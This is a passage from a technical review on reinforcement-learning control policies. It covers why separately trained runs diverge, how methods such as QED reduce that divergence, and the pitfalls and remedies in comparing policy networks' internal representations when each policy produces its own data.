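The proof splits $\log(\pi_1/\pi_2)$ for any action into two parts. The first is the gap between the two runs' value estimates for that action, divided by the temperature, which is at most $\Delta/\alpha \le \kappa$. The second is $\log(Z_2/Z_1)$, which is also at most $\kappa$ because each term in the sum $Z_2$ is at most $e^{\kappa}$ times the matching term in $Z_1$. In the example, a temperature of 1 gives $\kappa = 0.1$, so the divergence is at most $2\kappa = 0.2$. The actual divergence is far lower.

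In an idealised version of the algorithm, where both runs use the same temperature, their value estimates move closer together with every update. The temperature can therefore start high and fall to a small minimum as the runs learn.

This idealised algorithm can make runs agree even when a task has several equally good solutions. In the two-motor problem, every pair of forces that adds up to 1 earns the same reward, so the best maximum-entropy policy spreads its choices over all such pairs that the motors can produce. Two runs that do this have the same policy. The networks in the experiments can't spread their choices so freely, because they choose actions from a bell curve that has to be centred on one particular action.

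In practice, a run has no access to the value estimates of other runs. Many algorithms already train two value networks to limit overestimation, so Hussing and colleagues used the disagreement between these two networks as a substitute for disagreement between runs. Their method, Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), samples eight actions from the policy at each state, summarizes how far the two networks disagree on them, giving larger disagreements more weight, and raises the temperature accordingly. Early disagreement within a run accounted for 77% of the variance in disagreement between runs across tasks.

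The tests of QED covered 18 simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, swimming, and running on four legs. Each method produced ten policies per task, from training runs that differed only in their random seed. The divergence between every pair of policies was measured on states that the policies themselves reached, and other states could give a different result. QED was added to two algorithms. The first was a stabilised version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard maximum-entropy algorithm. The second, MAD-SAC, also trains on data from a learned model of the environment, which makes its value estimates more reliable for rarely tried actions.

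With standard training, SAC and MAD-SAC both earned high rewards but produced very large divergences between runs. QED reduced these divergences by a factor of up to about 100, and with a well-chosen setting it did so without lowering the reward. Reducing the divergence to about 1, the lowest level they reached, lowered MAD-SAC's reward by roughly 5% and SAC's by more than 10%. QED also slowed learning somewhat. Fixing the temperature at a high value made the policies more alike too, but at the lowest divergence the reward was about 7% lower than with QED.

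The difference between standard training and QED was visible in a simulated two-legged "cheetah" that had to run. Of three policies from standard training, one began with a small hop, one walked at first, and one made a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump. Three policies trained with QED all started with a wide jump.

The factor of 100 probably overstates how much more alike the behaviour became. For two bell curves with the same width $\sigma$ and centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the KL divergence is

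$$\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

so making both curves ten times wider divides the divergence by 100, even if the centres don't move. Hussing and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the policies' actions over 100 steps. It fell substantially as well, so the centres had moved closer together.

The bodies, physics and task rewards were the same with and without QED, so much of the spread between ordinary runs must come from the training method rather than the task. Each task may still have several good solutions. QED pulls every run towards the same reference policy, which chooses all actions equally often, and this may lead the runs to the same solution. But on tasks with more motors or joints, making the runs agree lowered the reward more, and the divergence often stayed above 1.

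### Two algorithms in one maze

Changing the algorithm can also change what a network learns internally, even if its behaviour stays the same. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks to find a goal in a simulated maze with six successive left-or-right choices. Both networks took a picture of the maze from above as input and had the same layers up to the output.

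One network learned with DQN, a value-based method that estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The other learned with PPO, the policy-gradient method that Yin and colleagues used for their arm. PPO adjusts action probabilities directly and estimates values only to make those adjustments less noisy. Both networks solved the maze.

Halvagal and colleagues compared two ways in which places in the maze can be equivalent. Two places have the same policy symmetry if the best action is the same in both. They have the same task symmetry if one can be turned into the other by a transformation $g$ that also relabels the actions and leaves the problem unchanged:

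$$P(s'\mid s,a) = P(gs'\mid gs,ga), \qquad r(s,a) = r(gs,ga)$$

Here $P$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and $r$ is the reward. In a two-by-two grid with the goal in the top right corner, the best move is right from the top left square and up from the bottom right square. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal through the goal swaps these two squares and swaps "right" with "up", so the squares are equivalent under the task's symmetry even though their best actions differ.

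Each network's activations were recorded at every place in the maze and compared within equivalent pairs. In the DQN network, pairs with the same task symmetry had similar activations, while pairs that shared only a best action were much less alike. In the PPO network, the pattern was reversed. This fits what each algorithm learns to compute. Symmetric places have the same value, so a network that predicts value can treat them alike, but a network that chooses actions directly has to distinguish places that need different actions.

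The two kinds of pair overlap too little to explain the result. Only 2.4% of all pairs had the same task symmetry, compared with 30% that shared a best action. About 62% of the symmetric pairs also shared a best action, which would explain why DQN showed some similarity for such pairs. Only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were symmetric, so the similarity in the PPO network can't have come from symmetry.

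DQN also keeps learning from stored past experience, while PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done. To separate the effect of this difference in data from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network with Deep SARSA, which learns values like DQN but uses fresh data like PPO. They trained it on a smaller maze, with a reward that rose as the agent approached the goal, and retrained DQN and PPO there too. The SARSA network showed the same task symmetry as DQN, so the cause seems to be the objective rather than the source of the data.

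The evidence for this result is narrow. For the main maze, the paper describes one trained network per algorithm, so it doesn't compare differences between algorithms with differences between seeds. In the game Pong, DQN represented mirror-image situations more alike than random pairs and PPO did not, but the effect was weak. The effect went in the same direction in a pole-balancing task, but there both networks also gave similar activations to situations in which they chose the same action. Halvagal and colleagues have not yet tested simulated bodies with many joints.

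Even so, the maze result is a reason to doubt that the geometry of learned features is universal. Two networks with the same design, inputs and task can both succeed and still organise the same places differently. In this case, the DQN network had a symmetry that the PPO network lacked.

Shi and colleagues make a more general version of this claim, though not about control policies. They propose that the training procedure and the objective each determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably across runs, and they prove this for two small models. The first is a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. Its output layer can undo any invertible map of the internal code. All these codes reconstruct the input equally well, so the training procedure determines whether distances in the code agree between runs. In the second model, networks learn which observations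 belong together, and two different objectives produce the same ordering of distances but different distances.

The experiments confirmed the main predictions for these two models, but several predictions failed for trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions. The proofs show that agreement between runs can depend on how training works, but they don't provide a rule for predicting when real policies will agree.

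### When demonstrations fix the behaviour

Imitation learning removes several of these sources of variation. The policy doesn't have to discover a strategy, and its actions don't affect its training data. If every demonstration of the two-motor task uses forces of $(0.5, 0.5)$, a policy that uses $(0.8, 0.2)$ has a squared error of 0.18, although both would get the maximum reward if the reward were based on total force. Training therefore pushes every seed towards the demonstrator's solution.

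*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) is the best recent test on a real robot. One operator recorded demonstrations of a cheap five-joint arm putting a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red balls. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on sets of 12 to 200 of these, then ran each trained policy on the same ten arrangements of the balls, with a 30-second limit. Changing the seed changed only the order of the training examples, the random noise used in training and, for policies trained from scratch, the initial weights.

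ACT, a transformer trained from scratch to predict the next 100 actions at once, showed little difference between seeds beyond what chance would produce. With 100 demonstrations, its four seeds scored 7, 10, 10 and 10 out of 10. One seed did somewhat worse overall, succeeding in 19 of 50 attempts while the others each succeeded in 27 or 28, but Cowling noticed this only after seeing the results and does not claim a real effect. The three models of π0.5, a large vision-language-action model, were also statistically indistinguishable at every number of demonstrations.

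SmolVLA, a smaller vision-language-action model, varied more, even though all its seeds started from the same pretrained weights. In many attempts the arm never began to move. The table lists the results for the four seeds, in the same order within each row:

| Demonstrations | Attempts in which the arm started, out of 10 | Successes, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9, 10, 5, 8 | 3, 9, 3, 6 |
| 200 | 2, 3, 6, 10 | 1, 3, 4, 7 |

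With 200 demonstrations, the differences in success between seeds mostly follow from how often the arm started. With 50 demonstrations, how often the arm started doesn't fully explain the differences, because one seed started nine times but succeeded only three times.

The problem with starting probably comes from the demonstrations, which begin with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moves the arm. SmolVLA predicts less than two seconds of movement at a time, so for the first frames of most demonstrations the correct prediction is to stay still. Later frames look almost the same but require the arm to move. The data therefore don't determine when to start, and policies trained with different seeds can behave differently. Diffusion Policy, which builds a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise, had the same problem. It failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts,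 but in only 15 of 150 after Cowling cut the pauses from the training data.

Diffusion Policy's seeds also differed in how often they recovered from a mistake. With 100 demonstrations, one seed scored 6 out of 10, and the other scored 0 in each of two tests. Both usually missed the ball on the first grasp, but the first seed often reached it later. A missed grasp puts the arm in situations that are probably rare in the demonstrations, so the data do little to determine what the policy does next. By contrast, first-grasp accuracy differed between seeds in only one of 20 comparisons across the four kinds of policy.

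These samples are small. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice on the same ten arrangements, the scores differed by 2 on average, and two scores out of 10 have to differ by about 6 before chance is an unlikely explanation. SmolVLA's scores of 3 and 9 barely meet that threshold. The difference among its four seeds at 50 demonstrations has a p-value of 0.022, but this was one of 20 tests, so about one would fall below 0.05 by chance. At 200 demonstrations, the evidence that SmolVLA's seeds differ in how often the arm starts is stronger, with a p-value of 0.001.

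Success counts also show little about how the arm moved. Two ACT policies that both score 10 out of 10 may take different paths to the ball, and nobody has trained policies by both imitation and reinforcement on this task and compared how much their movements vary between seeds. Imitation would probably produce less variation where the demonstrations are consistent, but that agreement would partly reflect one operator's habits. Similarly, the policies that Yin and colleagues put on their real robot learned by copying 80,000 simulated attempts from a policy trained by reinforcement, so any agreement among them would partly reflect that policy's habits. If it had come from a seed that dropped the peg, every copy would have learned to drop it too.

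## How can policies be compared when each one produces its own data?

Robots that move differently give their networks different observations. Any similarity score computed from the networks' activations therefore reflects both the networks and their inputs, and researchers have to separate the two before they can draw conclusions about shared features.

Two language models are easy to compare because a researcher can give both the same 1,000 captions. Row 50 of each activation matrix then comes from the same caption, so any difference between those rows comes from the models. Two walking policies each generate their own data as they run. At step 50 of a 1,000-step run, one robot may be in mid-stride while the other has both feet on the ground, so row 50 describes two different situations. This mismatch can make even two copies of one network look unrelated. For example, if a neuron follows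 $\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the phase of the stride, and the second robot starts a quarter of a stride later, the correlation between the neuron and its own copy is zero.

Giving both networks the same states removes that mismatch, but the researcher still has to decide which states to use.

### The answer depends on whose states count

Let $s$ be a robot's sideways lean, positive to the right. Suppose network A contains the feature $s$ and network B contains $|s|$. One control policy always leans the robot right and visits the states 1, 2 and 3. Another rocks it from side to side and visits −2, −1, 1 and 2.

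| States used | Feature A | Feature B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| −2, −1, 1, 2 | −2, −1, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 1, 2 | 0 |
| equal mixture of both sets | – | – | 0.50 |

The networks are the same in every row, and only the states change. The two networks' features are the same on the right-leaning policy's states, unrelated on the rocking policy's states, and partly correlated on a mixture. CKA for a single feature is the square of the correlation, so it gives 1, 0 and 0.25 respectively. Each number is correct for its own set of states, but a paper that reported only one would mislead its readers.

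Real networks show the same dependence. Klabunde and colleagues report that changing the input distribution significantly affects both CKA and Procrustes scores. They also find that pairs of models that look similar on familiar inputs tend to look similar on unfamiliar ones. So the ranking of pairs may stay the same even when a change of states alters their scores.

A single network can also produce different sets of states, depending on how its actions are chosen. Many policies output a probability for each action, and the engineer either samples an action or always takes the most probable one. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested both rules on the same trained networks in a set of video games with randomly generated levels. In one game, sampling scored 5.1 times as much as random play on new levels, while always taking the most probable action scored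 less than random play in all six training runs. The results differed so much that the two rules must have led the player through different situations, even though the weights were identical.

### A shared rhythm can look like shared features

In the leaning example, a poor choice of states could hide or exaggerate a difference. Walking data also inflate some scores almost regardless of what the networks compute.

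During a steady gait, nearly everything the robot senses rises and falls once per stride. Take two neurons from each network and suppose their activity consists of mixtures of $\sin\varphi$ and $\cos\varphi$:

$$x(\varphi) = M\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi\\ \sin\varphi\end{pmatrix}, \qquad y(\varphi) = N\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi\\ \sin\varphi\end{pmatrix}$$

The only requirement is that neither pair is degenerate, meaning that its two neurons don't simply rise and fall together. Then $M$ has an inverse, and

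$$y(\varphi) = N M^{-1} x(\varphi)$$

at every phase. Linear regression explains 100% of the variance. Testing the fit on held-out data, the usual safeguard, changes nothing, because the same map holds for every stride. Starting one robot later changes nothing either, since a shift in phase is itself a linear map.

For instance, let the first network's activity be $(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$ and the second's $(2\cos\varphi, \cos\varphi+\sin\varphi)$. The second network's first neuron is double the first network's first neuron, and its second neuron is the sum of the first network's two. CKA is stricter because it penalises uneven stretching, but it still comes to 0.80. In pairs like this, it cannot fall below 0.71 as long as one network's activity traces a perfect circle.

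The two networks may still work in entirely different ways. One could contain an internal oscillator that would keep running without input from the robot's sensors. The other could have no memory and pass the joint sensor readings through, so that its rhythm comes from the swinging legs. Real gait activity also contains faster components at multiples of the stride frequency, but these don't help distinguish the networks, because a layer whose activity spans the first five such frequencies, which takes ten dimensions, can predict any other signal built from them.

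Comparing individual features raises a related problem. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two features of the input may occur together in the test data even though the models rely on them to different extents. A robot's body can cause this. In a steady walk, a neuron that detects contact between foot and ground and a neuron that detects a straight knee may fire at the same moments of every stride, and only an unusual step would distinguish them. Physics can therefore make two policies look convergent when they are not, which matters a good deal for the hypothesis that physics causes convergence.

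A high sampling rate also inflates neighbour scores. At a hundred observations per second, the ten nearest neighbours of any moment may be mostly the frames just before and after it, and any two networks that respond smoothly to their inputs will agree on those neighbours. Shi and colleagues assume in their analysis of neighbour overlap that the test inputs are independent draws, but consecutive frames of one walk are not independent. Using widely spaced frames, or excluding neighbours from the same episode, avoids most of the problem.

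### Choosing a common set of states

The easiest remedy is to record one policy and feed its observations to the other network too, so that each row describes the same situation in both matrices. But the second network's training may not have included these situations, so its activations there could be close to arbitrary. Because the data comes from only one policy, the researcher should also repeat the comparison with observations recorded from the other. If the second network has memory, that memory would hold the consequences of the first policy's actions rather than its own.

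A mixture treats the policies equally. Hussing and colleagues needed one to measure how far policies from separate training runs disagree. Let $d^{\pi}$ be the state-visitation distribution of policy $\pi$, and let $\mathcal A$ be the training algorithm, so that each run draws a policy from $\mathcal A$. Their reference distribution is the average over runs,

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mathcal A}\big[d^{\pi}\big],$$

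and the disagreement between two policies is the average of some divergence $D$ over the states in it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\Big[D\big(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

In practice they approximated $\mu$ by pooling the test runs of all ten seeds. They considered using a fixed set of states from outside these runs, but rejected it because the states a robot visits are part of what it has learned. Policies could output very different actions in states that none of them ever reaches, and those differences would have little bearing on how they behave.

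The paper acknowledges that this choice scores two training methods on two different pools of states, so a lower number for one of them may partly reflect easier states. An algorithm that always produced the same useless policy would also get a perfect score, so the measure needs to be reported alongside reward.

Hussing and colleagues compared actions. If a researcher replaces $D$ with a measure of internal similarity, pooling brings in a new distortion. Suppose one robot walks in a crouch and the other walks upright. Take a feature from each network, and let the two features be unrelated within either robot's states, with a variance of 1. Let both average −2 on the crouching robot's states and 2 on the upright robot's. In an equal mixture each feature has a variance of $1 + 4 = 5$, their covariance is 4, and their correlation is therefore

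$$\frac{4}{5} = 0.8.$$

All of that agreement arises because both networks can tell crouching from standing. Scoring each robot's states separately would reveal this, so the separate scores should appear alongside the pooled score.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) offers a statistical correction, which regresses the similarities between the raw inputs out of the similarities between each network's representations and compares what remains. For the two robots, this should remove much of the gap between postures. The correction assumes that input similarity simply adds to whatever the network contributes. The method helped less in deeper layers, which are often the ones interpretability researchers care about, and the assumption seems to fail there.

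A third option is to reset a simulated robot to random joint angles and speeds, which favours neither policy. But most random states are useless because they put the robot partway through a fall that a competent policy would never have begun, and Hussing and colleagues' objection to outside states applies in full. Random resets make more sense when the policies were trained from varied starting situations, as Yin and colleagues' peg-inserting policies were. If a network has memory, a reset also doesn't determine what that memory should contain.

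Even in a simulator, it can be hard to put two policies in exactly the same state. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026), which tests how manipulation policies cope with sudden changes, found that reloading a saved state moved things by up to 1 cm. The benchmark therefore replays every action from the beginning in a fresh copy of the simulator. In 293 checks where nothing was supposed to change, 283 replays matched the original bit for bit and 290 had the same outcome on every instruction.

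### Matching moments instead of states

Researchers can also let each policy run on its own data and pair up equivalent moments. For walking, these could be every tenth of a stride, measured from one left footfall to the next. For an arm, they could be stages of the task, which CALVIN-MAX shows how to define without bias. Its basic marker is the first moment the gripper comes within 6 cm of the object, and others mark contact, transport and placing. The benchmark takes these markers from the simulator's record of the scene, which the policy never sees, and never uses success to choose them.

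Matching in this way keeps each network in the kinds of states it normally encounters, and it works even when the two robots have different bodies. But as the rhythm example showed, if only gait phase varies from row to row, any two non-degenerate rhythms will match. To get an informative comparison, the researcher has to subtract each network's average activity at each phase and check whether the remaining activity changes in similar ways when a step lands a little long or the trunk tilts more than usual. This remainder is small and noisy in a steady gait, and the researcher has to match the steps on those disturbances as well.

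Some strategies have stages that others lack. A policy that turns a peg by dropping and catching it has a moment when the peg is in the air, and a policy that keeps hold of the peg has no counterpart for it. Leaving such moments out of the comparison makes the policies look more similar than they are. It would be better to report how much of each policy's running time the matched stages cover.

CALVIN-MAX also provides evidence that a fair comparison has to match the arm's position and the policy's memory, if it has one, as well as the scene. Each case changes one thing, such as the camera position, and compares a run where the change is present when an instruction begins with one where the same change arrives while the arm is already moving. Across ten published policies, changes to what the robot sees lowered success rates by 5.4 percentage points less when they arrived mid-motion. Resetting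 the arm and the policy's memory to their state at the start of the instruction removed this benefit for every policy. Two recordings that show the same changed scene can therefore put the same policy in quite different situations.

### Pushing the robot

A robot walking with a steady gait visits only a small fraction of the states in which two networks might differ, and perturbing it reveals more of them. If someone holds a leg still for half a second, the internal oscillator from the rhythm example keeps oscillating, while the network without memory stops immediately. A sideways push would also distinguish the features $s$ and $|s|$ in a robot that otherwise leans only to the right.

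Comparing policies requires pairing every perturbed run with a matching run that is not perturbed. CALVIN-MAX keeps all actions identical up to the chosen moment, so that any later difference is due to the change, and its runs with no change show how much outcomes vary on their own. Pakdamansavoji compared success rates, but the same design would work for activations. One would record activations in both runs, subtract one set from the other, and compare the differences between policies.

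Two policies still don't receive quite the same disturbance, because the scene when it occurs depends on what each policy did earlier. CALVIN-MAX can fix in advance the kind of change, its strength and the rule for its timing, but not the exact position of the block. Similarly, a sideways push of 20 newtons is mild for a robot with its feet apart but severe for one balancing on a single leg. Strong pushes also have the same problem as random resets, because they put the robots in states that neither policy has learned to handle. Small pushes at several moments of the stride are therefore safer.

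### Comparing dynamics

A different approach gives up on matching rows and compares the rules by which activity changes over time. The best-known method is dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, built for recurrent networks. It has three steps. Each recorded moment becomes a longer vector that also includes the preceding moments, which helps when the recording misses part of the system. A regression then finds the matrix $A$ that best predicts the next vector from the current one. Finally, the method looks for the rotation or reflection $C$ that brings the two networks' matrices closest together:

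$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_{C}\,\lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1}\rVert_F$$

The distance is zero if one matrix is a rotated or reflected version of the other.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 networks of several architectures that had all learned to remember the latest pulse on each of three channels. A comparison of shapes grouped the networks by architecture. DSA gave distances close to zero, which was correct because earlier work had found the same arrangement of eight stable memory states in all of them. The researchers also took three kinds of network that accumulate evidence by different mechanisms and tuned the inputs until the average trajectories were indistinguishable. DSA separated the three kinds almost perfectly, while a comparison of shapes could not do so reliably.

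In a closed loop, however, DSA fails to distinguish the two walking networks. Activity in both rotates by the same angle at every time step, so the regression finds the same rotation matrix for each and the distance between them is zero. That matrix describes the dynamics of the network and body together. For a policy without memory, the recorded dynamics come entirely from outside the network.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *InputDSA*, extended the method to networks that receive inputs. They fit two matrices,

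$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + B\,u_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the network's activity, $u_t$ is its input, $A$ describes how the activity evolves by itself and $B$ how the input drives it. In a simulated test, groups of systems shared either their internal dynamics or their response to input, and the researchers could observe only two of 20 dimensions. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separated groups, the original method scored 0.6 at grouping systems by internal dynamics. The new one scored 0.94, and 0.83 at grouping them by response to input.

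Those test systems received random noise as input, which did not depend on what the systems did. A policy's observations do depend on its actions, and during a steady gait this can make the separation impossible. Let $R$ be the rotation that advances the stride by one step. The oscillator follows $x_{t+1} = R\,x_t$ and the memoryless network follows $x_{t+1} = R\,u_t$. If the legs keep time with the activity, then in suitable units $u_t = x_t$, and the recordings from either network fit all of these equally well:

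$$x_{t+1} = R\,x_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = R\,u_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = \tfrac12 R\,x_t + \tfrac12 R\,u_t$$

Huang and colleagues note that a limit of the method is that separating the two contributions can be intractable if the input is a linear function of the state. They also require an input varied enough to excite all of the network's responses. A push makes it possible to tell the two contributions apart, because $u_t$ and $x_t$ briefly differ and only one of the equations still fits.

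In some tasks, the inputs vary independently of what the policy does. Huang and colleagues trained 15 simulated flies to find the source of a smell in turbulent wind, where the smell comes and goes whatever the fly does. They then applied the method to the five most successful flies and to five that never found the source. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) compared networks that control a simulated swimmer. Conditions there were probably less favourable, because nearly everything such a swimmer senses follows from its own movements. The swimmer study also compares its most and least successful networks. Selecting networks by success matters in both studies, because successful controllers tend to visit similar states, and a linear fit to a nonlinear network depends on where the data lie. For example, the feature $|s|$ has a slope of 1 to the right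 of zero and −1 to the left, so recording the same network on each side can yield two different matrices.

The mathematics of DSA is also disputed. Two systems are conjugate if a continuous, reversible map carries the trajectories of one onto those of the other, and DSA was meant to detect conjugacy. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, show that matching the systems' matrices by rotation is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy. Conjugate systems can need a map that also stretches, which DSA doesn't consider, and systems that are not conjugate can have matrices that rotate onto each other perfectly. They propose allowing only alignments that a reversible map between the systems' states could produce. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) notes that the number of past moments in each vector also needs careful tuning.

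Unlike a brain's equations, an artificial network's are known, so networks can be compared through the functions that generate their activity. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) does this without recordings of driven behaviour. Researchers still have to choose which region of states and which inputs the comparison should cover, so the problem of choosing reference states remains in a milder form.

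### Running a stitched policy

An appealing way to use stitching on robots is to let the combined network control the body. The network then produces its own observations, and the reward shows whether the late layers can use what the early layers provide. No other remedy tests the representations under the conditions in which they have to work.

The map between the two halves still has to be trained on states that some policy visited, and the combined policy may soon reach states unlike them. In an unstable body, a small error where the halves join grows within a fraction of a second, so a fall doesn't prove that the representations were very different. Feedback can also hide a mismatch. For example, the arm controller adds up past errors and pushes with half the total, which halves the remaining error at every step. If faulty stitching makes the push 20% too strong, each step leaves 40%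 of the error instead of 50%, and the arm reaches its target faster. Researchers should therefore report how far the stitched policy's actions deviate from the original's, along with the reward.

### A minimum protocol

None of these remedies is sufficient alone, but a modest combination would catch most false results. The researcher does several training runs per condition, states the rule for choosing actions, and starts every policy from the same positions. The researcher then records each policy's own runs, keeps only widely spaced frames, and computes the similarity score separately on the first policy's states, the second's, and an equal mixture of both. If the scores differ substantially, the paper should report all of them. Finally, the researcher applies small pushes at fixed moments of the stride or task and compares each pushed run with a matching undisturbed one, to test whether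 the similarity holds outside the states the policies usually visit.

Four controls indicate what a score is worth:

| Control | How to read the result |
|---|---|
| Untrained networks that receive the same recorded observations | A high score means that the observations and the architecture already produce agreement |
| One network's rows in random order | A high score means that chance alone produces agreement |
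| One network's rows shifted in time by part of a stride | A high score means that a common rhythm is enough to produce agreement |
| One policy on two sets of states, paired by phase or stage | A low score means that differences in the data alone can produce disagreement |

The time shift is needed because ordinary shuffling can't show when a high score comes only from a shared rhythm. Shuffling destroys the match between the two rhythms, so the true score looks far above chance. After a shift of a quarter of a stride, regression still explains all the variance, which shows that two networks can score highly with nothing in common but their tempo.

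Comparing one policy with itself on two sets of states shows how much the data affects the similarity score, since any shortfall from a perfect score must come from the data. Suppose two policies, each run on its own states, score 0.60 when compared. If one policy run on both sets of states scores 0.65 against itself, most of the apparent difference between the networks comes from the data. If it scores 0.95, the networks probably do differ.

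The sample size is the number of training runs. A robot produces thousands of frames a minute, and treating them as independent would make almost any difference look significant. When testing game scores, Keshari correctly avoids counting repeated tests of one trained network as separate evidence, because they all use the same weights.

### Language models acting as agents

Language models face the same problem when their outputs affect what they read next, as when a model writes a program, runs it and reads the error message, or bargains with another model. Two such agents can start with the same instruction and have little text in common after a few steps. The problem does not arise for models that answer a fixed list of questions.

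Researchers can avoid this confound by measuring similarity on data that the policies did not produce. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) scores the similarity of pairs of language models on fixed material, including WikiText, a standard collection of encyclopedia articles, and then relates the scores to the outcomes of games the models play with each other. More similar models reached more cooperative outcomes. Both models read the same text, so differences in their data do not affect the similarity score, but the score describes how they represent encyclopedia articles and may not hold for the positions that arise in the games.

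Replaying data is easier for language models than for robots, because a researcher can give one agent's complete transcript to another model word for word, with no simulator to drift. The transcript is also less unfamiliar to the second model than another policy's gait is to a walking policy, since language models learn from text written by others. It can still contain plans and mistakes that the second model would not have made. The more a model was trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, the less its training data resembles another agent's transcript, and the more reason there is to score both agents on both sets of transcripts.

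## What has been found when the insides of control policies are compared?

Few researchers have compared the internals of separately trained control policies, and most who did used small networks. Recent studies of locomotion and manipulation often train several seeds, but they compare what the robots do. Hussing and colleagues compared the actions of ten seeds on pooled states, Yin and colleagues compared strategies, and Cowling compared success rates. None of these results shows whether the networks compute in the same way. (Vision-language-action models start from a pretrained backbone, so agreement among them needs a separate explanation.)

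### Pole balancers, a pendulum and an arm

Chang, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2019), in *Agent Embeddings*, compared networks that balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They believed they were the first to ask whether reinforcement learning agents converge on the same representations. They trained 74,000 networks, each with 30 hidden neurons, using different seeds, training times and settings. They then used these networks to train a generator, a further network that produces new sets of weights, and compared ten good and ten bad balancers sampled from it rather than the trained networks themselves. The good ones kept the pole up for about 191 of a possible 200 steps and the bad ones for about 29, compared with 22 for random pushes.

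All the networks received the same 10,000 states, so differences in their own data could not distort the result. Chang and colleagues correlated every hidden neuron in one network with every hidden neuron in another. They then matched the neurons, first using each partner only once and then letting neurons share partners. The "convergence distance" is the total correlation lost by requiring separate partners. Suppose two neurons correlate at 0.9 and 0.8 with one partner, and at 0.2 and 0.3 with another. Sharing the first partner gives a total of 1.7 and the best one-to-one match gives 1.2, so the distance is 0.5.

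| Group | Distance in hidden layer (standard deviation) | Distance in output layer (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Good balancers | 2.75 (1.96) | 0.32 (0.49) |
| Bad balancers | 3.13 (1.70) | 0.09 (0.11) |

Chang and colleagues concluded that policies that balance a pole well learn similar representations but make different decisions, and that policies that balance it badly make the same bad decisions despite having dissimilar representations. They suggest that the order of pushes matters little, because left-right-left-right and right-left-right-left both keep the pole up.

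The claim about hidden layers is weak. Ten networks make 45 pairs, and even if all the pairs were independent, a gap of 0.38 would be only about one standard error. The measure is also a poor guide to how alike two networks are. If every neuron in one network correlated at 0.1 with every neuron in the other, the distance would be zero. A generator may produce variants of a few basic networks, so its output can't show how much independent training runs differ. It also didn't reproduce its training set very faithfully. Networks sampled from the best group lasted 116 steps on average, compared with 185 for the trained ones.

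A less-cited figure from the same year comes from real training runs. *Zero-Shot Generalization Using Cascaded System-Representations* (Malik, 2019) plots the second-to-last layer of two networks that had learned to control a pendulum. The networks were trained with the same algorithm and settings, differed only in their seed, and performed equally well. The two plots look different, but Malik used them to motivate a new architecture and didn't report a similarity score. Plots of this kind also can't distinguish a real difference from a rotation. The two balancing robots with codes turned by 45 degrees would look different too.

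Rotation does seem to explain much of the difference between training runs for a robot arm. Jian, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Stitching*, trained a simulated arm to reach goals in four regions, using four random seeds. The layer they examined encodes information about the task, such as the position of the goal. Its activations didn't line up neuron by neuron across the four runs, but their geometry was similar: a transformation that nearly preserves distances, such as a rotation or reflection, related one run to another. The closed-loop confound is probably small here, because the position of the goal doesn't depend on how the arm moves.

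However, the geometry may not have come from training. Goals that are close together in space are also close together in the network's input, and many untrained networks would keep them close. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect with a simulated arm that had to grasp an object. They recorded three successful episodes and plotted how each policy's hidden layer arranged the states. In trained policies, states with similar rewards lay close together. The same was true of a policy with random weights when its input was a compressed code of the camera image from a separately trained autoencoder, but not when its input was the raw image. Four ways of choosing the random weights gave the same result.

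McInroe and colleagues compared pictures and did not score similarity between seeds, but their result provides the control that the four-seed comparison needs. Until someone applies the same analysis to untrained copies of Jian and colleagues' arm policy, nobody can tell how much of the shared geometry comes from training.

### An example of the closed-loop confound

Unpaired data can cause large errors in comparisons of activations from game-playing networks. Keshari fed one network 1,024 observations from levels it had trained on and 1,024 from new levels, then computed the CKA between the two sets of activations. The rows of the two matrices did not correspond, so the score should have been meaningless, yet it was 13 to 86 standard deviations above the scores from shuffled rows.

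The agreement came from timing, because the observations in each pair were from the same time step of an episode, and early moments of a game resemble other early moments. When Keshari compared two sets of training levels at matching time steps, the score was the same as when comparing training levels with new ones. In one game, shuffling one side's rows cut both scores by a factor of 5.6 to 7.0. In another, changing only how the observations were collected changed the score by a factor of 4.6 for one architecture and 6.3 for the other.

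The raw scores also exaggerated a difference between architectures. In the first game, one architecture scored 3.44 times as high as the other, but most of the gap came from differences in their chance scores. When each network was measured against its own chance score, the ratio was 1.14. The experiments used games rather than robots, with three seeds per condition, but a robot's steady gait would tie observations to time steps even more tightly.

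### Joining parts of different policies

Stitched policies avoid some of these problems because they run in a closed loop. The meaning of the result depends on how the researchers made the parts fit. If two ordinary networks work together unchanged, their features already match. If they work after someone fits a map between them, their features match up to that map. If they work only because both were trained with a special layer, that layer may have created the match.

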